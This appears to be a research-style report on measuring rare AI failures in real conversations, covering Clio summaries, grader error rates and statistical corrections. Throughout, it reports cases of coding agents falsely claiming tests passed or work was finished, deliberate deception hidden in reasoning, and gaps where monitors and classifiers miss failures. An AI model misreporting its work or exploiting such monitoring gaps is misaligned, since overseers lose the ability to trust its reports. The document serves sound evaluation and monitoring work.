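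The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but failures may cluster by person. Suppose the million conversations come from 200,000 people with five each, and the failure affects either all of a person's conversations or none. The sample then counts as only 200,000 independent observations. Even with a perfect grader, the upper limit is 15 per million, five times the limit calculated from a million independent conversations.

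A zero count also places no limit on the failure rate in conversations outside the frame. Suppose the frame covers 80% of conversations and the limit inside it is 3.3 per million, given a grader sensitivity of 0.9. If one in 1,000 of the remaining conversations contains the failure, the overall rate is at least 200 per million, about 60 times that limit. The frame also excludes conversations from other dates. Tamkin and colleagues drew their million conversations about general use from eight days in October 2024, so a zero count from that sample would not limit the rate of a failure that began in November.

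Even a very large sample can be too small for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million would have about a 90% chance of containing no case. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10 million, an analyst would need about 33 million conversations at a sensitivity of 0.9, or 100 million at 0.3.

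At the earlier estimate of $33 per 100,000 conversations for a yes-or-no question, those samples would cost about $11,000 and $33,000. A large company could afford that, but the estimate assumes a small, cheap model, which may have the lower sensitivity. Williams and colleagues graded their samples with GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort. They suggest that future studies could oversample conversations where failures are more likely and then correct for the bias. This works only if some of the failures are in the groups the analyst oversamples.

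The 3/N rule applies when a grader answers a fixed question for every conversation. We can't set the same limit just because Clio shows no suspicious cluster, since a few cases may sit unnoticed in a large cluster about something else, or Clio may have removed their cluster for being too small. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the absence" of a pattern, because harmful behaviour could go undetected through faults in the pipeline or deliberate concealment. They also say Clio is not useful for finding rare but potentially very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

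### Ordinary use and determined users

A low prevalence means that a failure was rare across all the users in the sample, not that it would be rare for someone trying to cause it. A determined user chooses the situation, so their success depends on how often the model fails in that situation. A request that almost nobody makes may produce the failure nearly every time without noticeably raising the average.

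Repetition increases the risk further. If a harmful request succeeds on 1% of independent attempts, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that correctly reported a 1% failure rate for that request would not measure this person's chance of success.

The average is also insensitive to small groups. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users can cause a serious failure whenever they want. A random sample of a million users would miss all 100 about 87% of the time. If the failure is dangerous help for someone planning an attack, those 100 people could matter more than millions who encounter a minor error.

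Behaviour can also change after the measurement. People adapt when a company blocks what they were doing. A person or group may spread activity over several accounts, so each account looks ordinary and a count per account no longer corresponds to people. Others learn of a technique only later, perhaps because somebody published it. A failure with zero cases in one month can then become common in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. The 95% limit from the earlier sample doesn't account for these changes, because it covers only random fluctuation.

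Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest values to forecast how risk grows with the scale of deployment. As the number of queries increases, at least one is more likely to have an unusually high probability, even if the average stays the same.

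The forecasts by Jones and colleagues still depend on which queries they start from. The researchers hope that past queries will be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, which is least plausible when people are looking for new ways to cause a failure. They propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This could give a company some warning that users were getting closer to a serious failure, if the users' earlier attempts appeared in the traffic it was monitoring.

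## What a summary keeps and what it loses

A Clio summary answers one question about a conversation and normally leaves out whatever that question doesn't cover. Suppose two people each ask Claude to fix a date-parsing bug and run the project's tests. In the first conversation, Claude fixes the bug, runs the tests and correctly reports that they pass. In the second, it edits the code and reports that the tests pass without running them. Clio's usual facet records only the request, so both conversations can get the same summary and end up in the same cluster. Most red-team findings concern what the model did, so a count based on this facet can miss them even if every summary is accurate.

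### Asking what the assistant did

The request facet sometimes picks up an outcome. The prompt that Tamkin and colleagues published tells the model to avoid mentioning Claude, but two of its three sample summaries describe how the conversation went. In one, the right answer took several attempts, and in the other, the AI refused. A summary might therefore include a false claim if the user noticed it and complained, but probably not if the user never noticed, so the count would over-represent failures that users catch.

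Summarising is partly meant to remove differences between conversations. *Urania* (2025), which builds a simplified version of Clio, explains that this step brings together conversations with similar content but different structure. This helps an analyst count topics, but it hides failures that lie in details the summary omits.

An analyst can write a facet about the assistant instead, but small changes in wording alter the answer. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values Claude expresses, includes a WildChat conversation in which a user wanted shorter titles for products such as artificial cakes. One facet covered all the values the assistant demonstrated, and the model answered "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". Another covered only values the assistant stated explicitly, and the model answered "none", which is as reasonable as the first answer.

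For false claims of finished work, a usable question might be:

> Did the assistant claim to have completed a task or step that it had not completed? Compare each claim with the user's request and the record of the assistant's actions. Count only claims about the assistant's own work, not text it drafted for the user. Answer "yes", "no", "not applicable" if there was no task, or "cannot tell" if the transcript lacks the evidence.

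The comparison with the request matters because an agent can do a lot of work and still overstate the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, 69.3% of its total, as overstating success. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in the contributor's copy of the project. A grader that only checked whether the agent had run the tests would have found nothing wrong.

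In another case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent said all tasks were complete, but for some tables its code exited before making sure the indexes existed. A grader would have to read the code to notice this.

The instruction about drafted text guards against a mistake that reviewers found in *Values in the Wild*. When Claude wrote persuasive text for a user, the model often recorded Claude as strongly supporting the user's values. Similarly, if Claude drafts an email telling the user's manager that a project is finished, a grader could mistake that for a claim about Claude's own work.

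The "cannot tell" answer keeps unverifiable claims from counting as honest ones. If a grader answers "yes" for 30 of 1,000 conversations and "cannot tell" for 120, the failure rate could be from 3% to 15%, even if every definite answer is right.

Once a fixed question has found the relevant conversations, summaries can describe them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio this way to study whether conversations with Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 first rated the severity of each kind of distortion from the transcript. It then summarized how Claude and the user had behaved, and Clio clustered the summaries. The rates for each severity level came from the ratings, so they didn't depend on whether the summaries mentioned the problem.

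### Clio's accuracy tests

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage of Clio in 2024, with the Claude models of the time.

| Stage | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 real conversations, half random and half flagged by safety tools | 96% accurate overall, 93% for random and 98% for flagged conversations |
| Cluster assignments | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there |
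| Cluster titles | The same 183 clusters | 99% accurate for random and 96% for flagged conversations |
| Hierarchy | 1,094 assignments to higher-level clusters | 97% accurate |
| Recovery of ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 topics | 94% accurate |
| Recovery of concerning topics | 19,488 synthetic conversations on 18 topics | 84% accurate |

The summaries mainly went wrong in long conversations on several topics, where they sometimes left out requests. They typically kept the more harmful ones. This helps an investigator looking for abuse, but it could make harmful requests seem more common than they are. When a summary leaves out an ordinary coding request, it also leaves out any false claim the AI made in its answer.

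Flagged conversations count for half of the overall 96% but are probably a much smaller share of real traffic, so the 93% for random conversations is a better guide to ordinary use. That figure comes from only 100 conversations, and the true value could plausibly be from 86% to 97%.

To test the assignments, reviewers looked through each cluster for conversations that didn't belong, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. The 3% error rate therefore measures how pure the clusters are, much like a grader's precision. It doesn't measure how many similar conversations ended up in other clusters, so an analyst can't use it to judge whether a cluster's size is too low.

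The synthetic test checked the summaries and clusters together. Tamkin and colleagues chose a list of broad topics, and Claude invented subtopics, wrote user prompts and continued the conversations. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the topics, then matched each cluster to a topic on the list. Accuracy varied little across 15 languages, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

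Tamkin and colleagues give several likely reasons for the lower score on concerning topics. Claude was evasive about some of the material, both when it wrote the conversations and when it analysed them. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

This test was easier for Clio than normal use, because the list of broad topics was already correct. When Clio had to generate its own topics, it put many questions about geopolitics in a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst looking for political conversations could easily overlook that category.

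### Why these figures are not sensitivities

These results are averages over everything people use Claude for, so a rare failure hardly affects them. They don't measure the share of false claims that Clio would catch. If 0.1% of conversations contained a false claim of finished work, a summariser that omitted every one of those claims but made no other mistake would still be 99.9% accurate.

The test samples were also too small to contain many false claims. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. The 100 flagged conversations don't make up for this, because safety tools flag harmful content, and a false report about a bug fix usually looks harmless.

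The synthetic sets were larger, but they tested whether Clio could recover topics, and the ordinary set averaged about 970 conversations per topic. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations would appear in only about 19 conversations in that whole set. Synthetic conversations are also cleaner than real ones, since Claude wrote each one around a chosen subtopic. Real users change the subject, and they use slang and sarcasm, which Tamkin and colleagues say the summariser can misread.

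A direct test would take conversations that people have confirmed contain the failure and count how many of their summaries mention it. If 60 of 100 did, the sensitivity of the summary stage would be about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 69%. The company could then use that estimate to correct its published count.

Later studies have tested other facets. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Clio to match conversations to tasks in a US government-sponsored database of occupations. In a check of 150 conversations, people accepted 95.3% of the labels at the broadest level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the most specific. Red-team findings are usually narrow categories too, so accuracy on broad topics probably overstates how well a grader would detect them.

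*Values in the Wild* tested facets that described Claude's behaviour, which is closer to what a failure count would measure. Reviewers of 80 conversations agreed with 98.8% of the outputs on the values Claude expressed, but only 90.0% on how it responded to the user's values. They judged answers the model had already given, which can make agreement more likely, and the study did not test whether reviewers agreed with one another. It relied on the 2024 validation for the task facet and did not retest it.

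Both studies used conversations that people submitted as feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy allows researchers to read. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these probably differ from ordinary use. The difference could matter a great deal for false claims, because a user who notices one may be more likely to send feedback, and their complaint may make the failure easier for a model to detect.

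Sharma and colleagues used newer models in their validation and found that over 95% of Opus 4.5's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A model could miss every severe case by rating it as moderate, and those ratings would still be within one level of the human's.

### What summaries of conversations leave out

Reviewers can miss an omission even when they read the summary carefully. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no text to inspect. A summary can leave out the one fact that mattered even if every statement in it is true.

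A more accurate summariser may still leave out important details. *SAUCE* (2026) measured accuracy and coverage separately for four models summarising conversations. GPT-4o's summaries were the most accurate but covered less detail than other models' summaries. DeepSeek-R1 had the best coverage but the worst accuracy. A smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 covered less, which is a concern for systems that use small models to reduce costs.

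The closest evidence to Clio's task comes from *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), which examined summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, wrote the summaries from a prompt that told it to include all necessary details. Human annotators found that 29.7% of the summaries left out at least one turn, most often one from the middle of the conversation.

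They also found that 20.8% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact. In one example, the assistant says it is looking up a recipe online. A summary stating that the assistant began looking up a recipe is wrong, because the summariser can't know whether it did. In the date-parsing example, the same error would produce "Claude fixed the bug and ran the tests". This is worse than leaving the claim out, because a grader reading the summary would count a false claim as a success.

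These rates don't transfer directly to Clio. Its summaries are at most two sentences long, while those in *DIAL-SUMMER* had two to nine, so Clio has less room for each turn. But unlike a general summary, a Clio facet can direct the model to one specific matter.

Omissions are easier to detect when the analyst knows what to look for. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes omissions as the most common failure in medical summaries written by language models. Its tool has to learn which facts matter from clinicians' past summaries, whereas an analyst counting how often a red-team finding occurs in real conversations already knows which fact matters.

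Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary contains a specific fact by replacing that fact in the source with alternatives and leaving the summary unchanged. A language model then estimates how likely the summary is, given each version of the source. The estimate should change noticeably if the summary contains the fact, and change less if the summary omits it.

A company could try a simpler version with its own summariser. It would take a transcript in which Claude ran the tests, make a copy in which it didn't, and summarise both. If the two summaries in each pair are the same across many such pairs, the facet can't detect the failure.

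### Summaries of agents' work

Agent transcripts are harder to summarise because the evidence of a failure may be a single command among hundreds. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) examined summaries of coding agents' runs that covered the goal, the files explored, the edits and the overall path. Passing and failing runs differed most clearly in the final code, while the summaries mainly preserved how each agent had worked. Clustering such summaries could therefore group passing and failing runs together if the agents had used similar methods.

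Summarising each step separately keeps more of the evidence. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a system for catching misdirected actions by computer-using agents. After every action, the system writes a short description of what the agent did and what visibly changed on the screen. If an agent claimed to have run the tests, a grader could look for that step in a log of these descriptions. The log would still omit changes that didn't appear on the screen, and for a run of several hundred steps it would be far longer than Clio's two sentences.

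### Failures visible only in the model's reasoning

Some failures leave no evidence in the conversation or the tool record. Suppose a test command times out and the agent reports that the tests passed. The user sees the same messages whether the agent misread the timeout as a success in its hidden reasoning, or noted there that the tests never finished and planned to report a pass anyway.

Both runs count if the failure pattern is any false claim of finished work, and a grader can find them from the tool record. But if the pattern is deliberate deception, only the second run counts, and a grader needs the reasoning to tell it from the first. A summary based on the visible conversation can't show which run was deceptive, however good the summariser is.

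Tamkin and colleagues say Clio handles function calls, system prompts, images and metadata specially when it prepares transcripts, but they do not mention hidden reasoning. Their accuracy figures therefore do not support a count of deliberate deception.

If the company has kept the model's reasoning, a system can analyse it separately. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) presents a tool that divides each turn into the agent's observations, reasoning and action, then looks for signs of particular behaviours in the reasoning and the action. An analyst could use such a record to count all false claims and, separately, those that the reasoning shows to be deliberate. The second count would be a minimum, because a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its answer.

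### How losses multiply

A case has to survive every stage to reach the final count. If each stage's sensitivity is measured on the cases that survived the stage before, the overall sensitivity is the product:

s = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …

Sharma and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen out irrelevant conversations before the more expensive model rated the rest. The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. If the next stage also detected 90% of the cases it received, the two stages together would detect about 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

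If a company measures two stages separately on the full set of cases and each has 90% sensitivity, their combined sensitivity could be anywhere from 80%, if they miss different cases, to 90%, if they miss the same ones. It is 81% only if the stages miss cases independently. Testing the whole pipeline would measure the combined sensitivity directly.

Suppose a million conversations include 500 with a false claim of finished work, and the analyst uses a summary facet about the assistant's behaviour:

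| Stage | Assumed share kept | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 90% | 450 |
| Summary mentions the false claim | 60% | 270 |
| Clio puts the case in a recognisable cluster | 97% | 262 |

Leaving aside false flags, the measured prevalence would be 0.026%, about half the true 0.05%. Perfect clustering would recover only 8 more cases. If 90% of the summaries mentioned the claim, the final count would rise to 393.

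A grader that reads the transcripts avoids the losses from summarising and clustering. It would find 378 of the 450 cases that passed the screen if it had the 84% sensitivity that OpenAI estimated for its deception monitor. But the screen has to suit the failure being measured. The screen Sharma and colleagues used removed purely technical uses of Claude, so it would discard many false claims about code before a grader read them.

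The summary pipeline in the table detects only 52% of cases, so finding none in a million conversations would give a 95% upper limit of about 5.7 per million, instead of 3 per million.

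## How labelling mistakes distort the count of a rare failure

A grader that misses cases makes a failure look rarer than it is. But graders also flag some conversations that contain no failure, and when the failure is rare, these false flags can far outnumber the real cases.

### The flag rate and the true rate

Let p be the true prevalence. The grader flags a share of the true cases equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the non-cases equal to one minus its specificity. The share of all conversations that it flags is therefore:

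flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a company grades 1,000,000 conversations, and 1 in 10,000 contains a false claim of finished work. Its grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999, flags 90 of the 100 true cases and wrongly flags about 1,000 (0.1%) of the other 999,900 conversations. The total is about 1,090 flags, or 0.109% of conversations, which is about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. Only about 8% of the flags are correct.

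The same grader does well on common failures:

| True prevalence | Flag rate | Flag rate ÷ true prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | 0.9 | 99% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 101 | 0.9% |

Below a prevalence of about 0.1%, the flag rate hardly changes as the failure gets rarer, because nearly all flags are false. A company that published a rate of 0.1% for each of five rare failures might only have measured its grader's false-flag rate five times.

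*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and false negatives cancel when the true prevalence is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is about 1% for this grader. The flag rate is too high when the true prevalence is below that value and too low when it is above.

### Subtracting the expected false flags

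If the company knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for p. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the expected false flags, and the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for missed cases. The formula works only if the grader is more likely to flag a true case than a non-case, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. In the worked case, the formula gives the correct rate, (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000.

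But the numerator is a small difference between two similar numbers, so a small error in the specificity can make the result badly wrong. If the company believes the specificity is 0.9992 instead of 0.9990, the corrected prevalence is 3.2 in 10,000, about three times the true value. If it believes 0.9989, the result is slightly below zero. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. Using 0.80 instead of 0.90 gives 1.1 in 10,000.

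No ordinary test can measure specificity that precisely. If people checked 10,000 conversations without the failure, they would expect the grader to have wrongly flagged 10, but by chance the number could easily be from 4 to 17. The corrected prevalence would be nearly 8 in 10,000 if the number were 4, and far below zero if it were 17.

Published tests of graders can be much smaller than this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to a model's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model judged 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs correctly, which gives an estimated specificity of 96.8%, with a plausible range of about 91% to 99%. This may be good enough for something common. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, even a perfect score on 94 non-cases would be nearly useless,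 because the false-flag rate could still be as high as 3%.

Even if the specificity were known exactly, the corrected prevalence would still have a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 1.7 in 10,000, because the number of false flags in a million conversations varies by chance from one sample to the next.

The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader that checked AI agents handling transactions for real customers. The grader found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one case it flagged nothing, so the formula could not return a positive prevalence, whatever sensitivity the researchers put in. They conclude that a near-zero flag rate gives no information about the true prevalence. That is too strong if the sensitivity is known, because the 3 / (s × N) limit would still apply. But the researchers had measured only the share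 of defect types that the grader could recognise, and the formula needs the share of defective turns that it flags.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the denominator of the correction formula, known as Youden's J, before trusting a corrected figure. When J is close to zero, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. Checking J helps identify bad graders, but a high J, such as the 0.899 in the worked case, does not make the correction safe for a rare failure. J gives equal weight to mistakes on cases and on non-cases, while 9,999 of every 10,000 conversations are non-cases. For a rare failure, a better check is whether the false-flag rate is well below the expected prevalence.

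### Checking flagged and unflagged conversations separately

A company can avoid estimating specificity by having people check some of the grader's decisions. They read a random sample of the flagged conversations and another of the unflagged ones, and weight each result by the size of its group:

p = share flagged × share of flagged that are true cases + share unflagged × share of unflagged that are true cases

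In the worked case, suppose people check 400 of the 1,090 flagged conversations and find 33 true cases. That implies about 90 true cases among all the flags, plausibly between 65 and 124. The false flags no longer inflate the count, because people have identified them.

The unflagged group is harder to check because only 10 of its 998,910 conversations are missed cases. If people read 10,000 unflagged conversations, they have about a 90% chance of finding no missed cases. If they find none, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of 0.03%, which is three times the failure's true prevalence in all traffic and means that up to 300 missed cases could remain. To lower that limit to the actual 10 cases, people would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations without finding any, but a sample that large would probably contain a few.

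The company could therefore say that the million conversations contained between about 65 and 420 cases. This range is wide, but it excludes the raw count of 1,090 and has a firm lower end, which the Rogan–Gladen correction could not provide. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns cases the grader may have missed.

Precision can vary widely between categories. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 public reports of security incidents into 20 kinds of risk, then corrected the counts using human judgements of 1,200 incidents. Precision was 93% for the best categories and 13% for the worst, which the models confused with a neighbouring category. Correcting every count with the average precision would have badly distorted the counts for both the best and the worst categories.

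Lambros and Wilson also had too few checks for some of their data. One category had a single precision check, so its estimated precision of 33% came with a 90% interval from 3% to 78%. All 323 of their direct precision checks came from vulnerability databases, so they had to assume a wide range of possible precision values for news reports of harm. A company that checked flags only from English coding conversations would face the same problem with the rest of its traffic.

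### Prediction-powered inference

Recent work on language-model graders often uses a method called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of conversations that the grader has also labelled. The analyst works out how far the grader's rate exceeds the human rate in that sample, then subtracts the excess from the grader's rate in all the traffic:

p = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in the checked sample − human rate in the checked sample)

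A typical sample of 100,000 conversations from the worked case would contain 10 true cases and 109 flags. The grader's flag rate of 0.109% would exceed the true rate by 0.099 percentage points, and subtracting that excess gives 0.01%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the grader gets:

p = human rate in the checked sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the checked sample)

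PPI++ is the same as the original method when λ = 1 and ignores the grader when λ = 0. The analyst picks the λ that gives the least random error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the original method has less random error than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ does as well as the most efficient method the paper derives.

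These advantages depend heavily on how common the failure is. The table below, calculated with the formulas from Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, gives the number of human labels needed to reduce the standard error (the typical size of the random error) to a quarter of the true prevalence. It assumes that people label a random sample and that the grader has labelled an unlimited number of other conversations. The first column is for the grader from the opening section's table, which has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 98.9%, and the second is for the grader from the worked case.

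| Method | Failure in 5% of conversations | Failure in 0.01% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People's labels only, no grader | 300 | 160,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 155 | 2,000,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 115 | 1,600,000 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 100 | 148,000 |

For the common failure, using the grader reduces the number of labels needed by up to two thirds. For the rare failure, the first two corrections need at least ten times as many labels as working without the grader, and PPI++ needs only 7% fewer. PPI++ avoids the increase because it gives this grader a weight of only about 0.08.

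Lee and colleagues similarly find that their method for correcting a grader, which is based on Rogan and Gladen's, has the largest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. They tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

With a better grader, one whose specificity was 0.99999, there would be only about 10 false flags in a million conversations, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would need about 38,000 labels. With the existing grader, the company gains more by choosing which conversations to read, because a random sample of 100,000 contains only about 109 flagged conversations, while the two-group method samples flagged conversations directly.

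### Who supplies the trusted labels

All these corrections need trustworthy labels, which usually come from people reading conversations, and Clio exists largely so that people don't have to read them. This conflict is worst for rare failures, because reviewers would mostly read private conversations that had nothing wrong with them. In the worked case, a reviewer who read every flagged conversation would read about 1,000 without a failure to find 90 with one. The sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain no failures.

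Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic staff may read conversations only for limited purposes, which include audits of safety infrastructure. But checking 400 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations for a single failure pattern would take about 50 times as much reading as their test of 200 summaries.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports good results from prediction-powered inference with only 5% of the data labelled. On three benchmarks of exam-style questions, the method's uncertainty ranges covered the true rankings 89% to 95% of the time. For a million conversations, labelling 5% would mean reading 50,000. The paper also offers a Bayesian method for cases with no trusted labels, but it has to assume how accurate the graders are. For a rare failure, the estimate would depend mostly on the assumed false-flag rate.

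A company could instead get its labels from material that people may read freely. Each source has a different weakness:

| Source of labels | What it can help measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users who agree to be read | Sensitivity and precision on recent, real conversations | People who agree, or who send feedback, may use the model differently |
| Public datasets | How often the grader flags harmless material | Different users, tasks and models |
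| Synthetic conversations | Sensitivity to a known failure pattern | Cases may be too obvious, and harmless material too ordinary |
| A stronger model as judge | Disagreements with the grader, at any scale | Both models may make the same mistakes |

Consenting users are probably the best of these, particularly if the company invites people at random instead of relying on feedback. It could then compare the volunteers' tasks with those in ordinary traffic and reweight the results, although this would not correct for differences it could not see.

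A grader's specificity on a public dataset may not match its specificity on a company's own traffic, because the mix of harmless conversations differs. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that both differed considerably from Claude.ai traffic. WildChat had many requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations testing a model's limits, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. A grader could have a specificity of 0.999 on one of these datasets and 0.997 on Claude.ai. That difference would be too small to matter for a common failure, but the 2,000 extra false flags per million conversations would distort the count of a rare one.

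Synthetic cases are better for measuring sensitivity, since the company knows which ones contain the failure. It can also take a real red-team finding and vary the task, language and length. Specificity is harder to test this way because false flags often come from harmless material that nobody would think to invent. A team writing harmless test conversations probably wouldn't include the Dungeons & Dragons statistics that set off Anthropic's safety classifiers.

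Whatever the source, the person labelling should decide before seeing the grader's answer. Otherwise they may accept the grader's mistakes, and the grader will seem more accurate than it is. Lambros and Wilson had their reviewer judge each incident from its text before showing how the three models had voted.

### A model's score as the truth

When Tamkin and colleagues looked for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, they used Claude's concern scores, from 1 to 5, as the ground truth instead of human labels. They justified this with a test on 200 conversations, in which Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's.

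A rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put the conversations in a similar order. This suits Tamkin and colleagues' purpose of comparing clusters, but it does not show that the scores agree on how many conversations are harmful. If Claude scored every conversation that people rated 1 to 4 one point higher, the order would barely change, but the 3s would become 4s. A company that counted every score of 4 or more as harmful could then report several times too many harmful conversations.

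The sample also made high agreement easier. Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of the 200 conversations, so many were clearly harmful and many were clearly harmless. In ordinary traffic, where most conversations are harmless, the ranking would depend much more on small distinctions. The 0.84 also cannot be converted into a false-flag rate. Measuring that rate would take more than 100 random conversations.

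Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average concern score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The two figures for a cluster can be close even if Claude and the classifiers disagree about individual conversations. If Claude gave high scores to 30 of the 100 conversations in a cluster and the classifiers flagged a different 30, the cluster would look like a good match.

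The clusters where the two disagreed were the useful ones. They included the uncensored-novel and role-play clusters, with flag rates of only 60% and 31%, and harmless clusters about CVs and choosing profile pictures. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that CVs caused false alarms because they contain a lot of personal information, as attempts to target or track people often do.

These percentages suggest where a classifier might need improvement, but they would estimate its sensitivity only if every conversation in the cluster were a true case. If only half of the role-play conversations broke the rules and all the flags were correct, the classifiers would have caught 62% of the violations, not 31%.

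The concern score is also a poor basis for counting model failures, because it rates how concerning the whole conversation is. The prompt's example of a 4 is a conversation involving potential self-harm, which could get that score because of what the user wrote, even if Claude responded well. Tamkin and colleagues note that Claude may still have refused a harmful request that a classifier missed. If Claude falsely claimed to have finished a task, though, the scorer and the safety classifiers would probably both rate the conversation as benign and miss the failure.

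A stronger model given a precise question about the failure would avoid some of these problems. It could reread the 1,090 flagged conversations and remove most of the obvious false alarms. But if it accepts the same convincing false claims as the first grader, both will miss the same failures, and the company will overestimate the first grader's sensitivity. Someone still has to compare the stronger model with human labels for that failure.

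### When a trend survives a constant error

A company may care less about the exact prevalence than about whether it is rising. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one month to the next, most of the error cancels:

change in flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in prevalence

The flag rate then moves in the same direction as prevalence and, in the worked case, by about 90% as much. If prevalence doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, there are 100 more failures per million, and flags rise by 90, from 1,090 to 1,180 per million.

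However, the flags greatly understate the relative change. The failure rate has doubled, but flags have risen by only 8%. The increase of 90 flags is also less than twice the standard error for the difference between two samples of a million, which is about 48, so a company could easily dismiss it as noise.

The bigger danger is that the error rate changes with the mix of conversations. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.2% of coding conversations and 0.05% of others. If coding rises from a third of traffic to 40%, the overall false-flag rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. This adds 100 false flags per million conversations, more than the 90 extra flags that would appear if the failure became twice as common. Similarly, a safety classifier that often wrongly flags CVs could make harmful use appear to rise whenever more people are applying for jobs.

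Sensitivity can change too, especially when the company releases a new model. Suppose the new model makes false claims twice as often but words them more convincingly, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The grader would catch 90 cases per million both before and after the release, so the failure rate would seem unchanged.

Fiedler's test of two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, put Gemma even further behind, at 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead,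 about three times the true gap.

The graders in this test were poor, with a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so a good grader would not normally produce errors this large. But on mathematics questions, where the graders were better and their accuracy did not clearly differ between the models, the shared correction still turned a near tie into a gap of 6 to 9 points. Fiedler therefore advises companies to report the grader's error rates for each model and to justify any decision to use the same rates for both.

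Old human labels can also hide a trend. Suppose staff measured the precision of the flags at 8% in the first month and did not check again. If the failure then doubled, they would multiply the 1,180 new flags by the old precision, add the estimated 10 missed cases, and report about 107 cases instead of 200. Lee and colleagues show that this kind of correction fails when prevalence changes, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem, but it still requires a nearly exact estimate of specificity.

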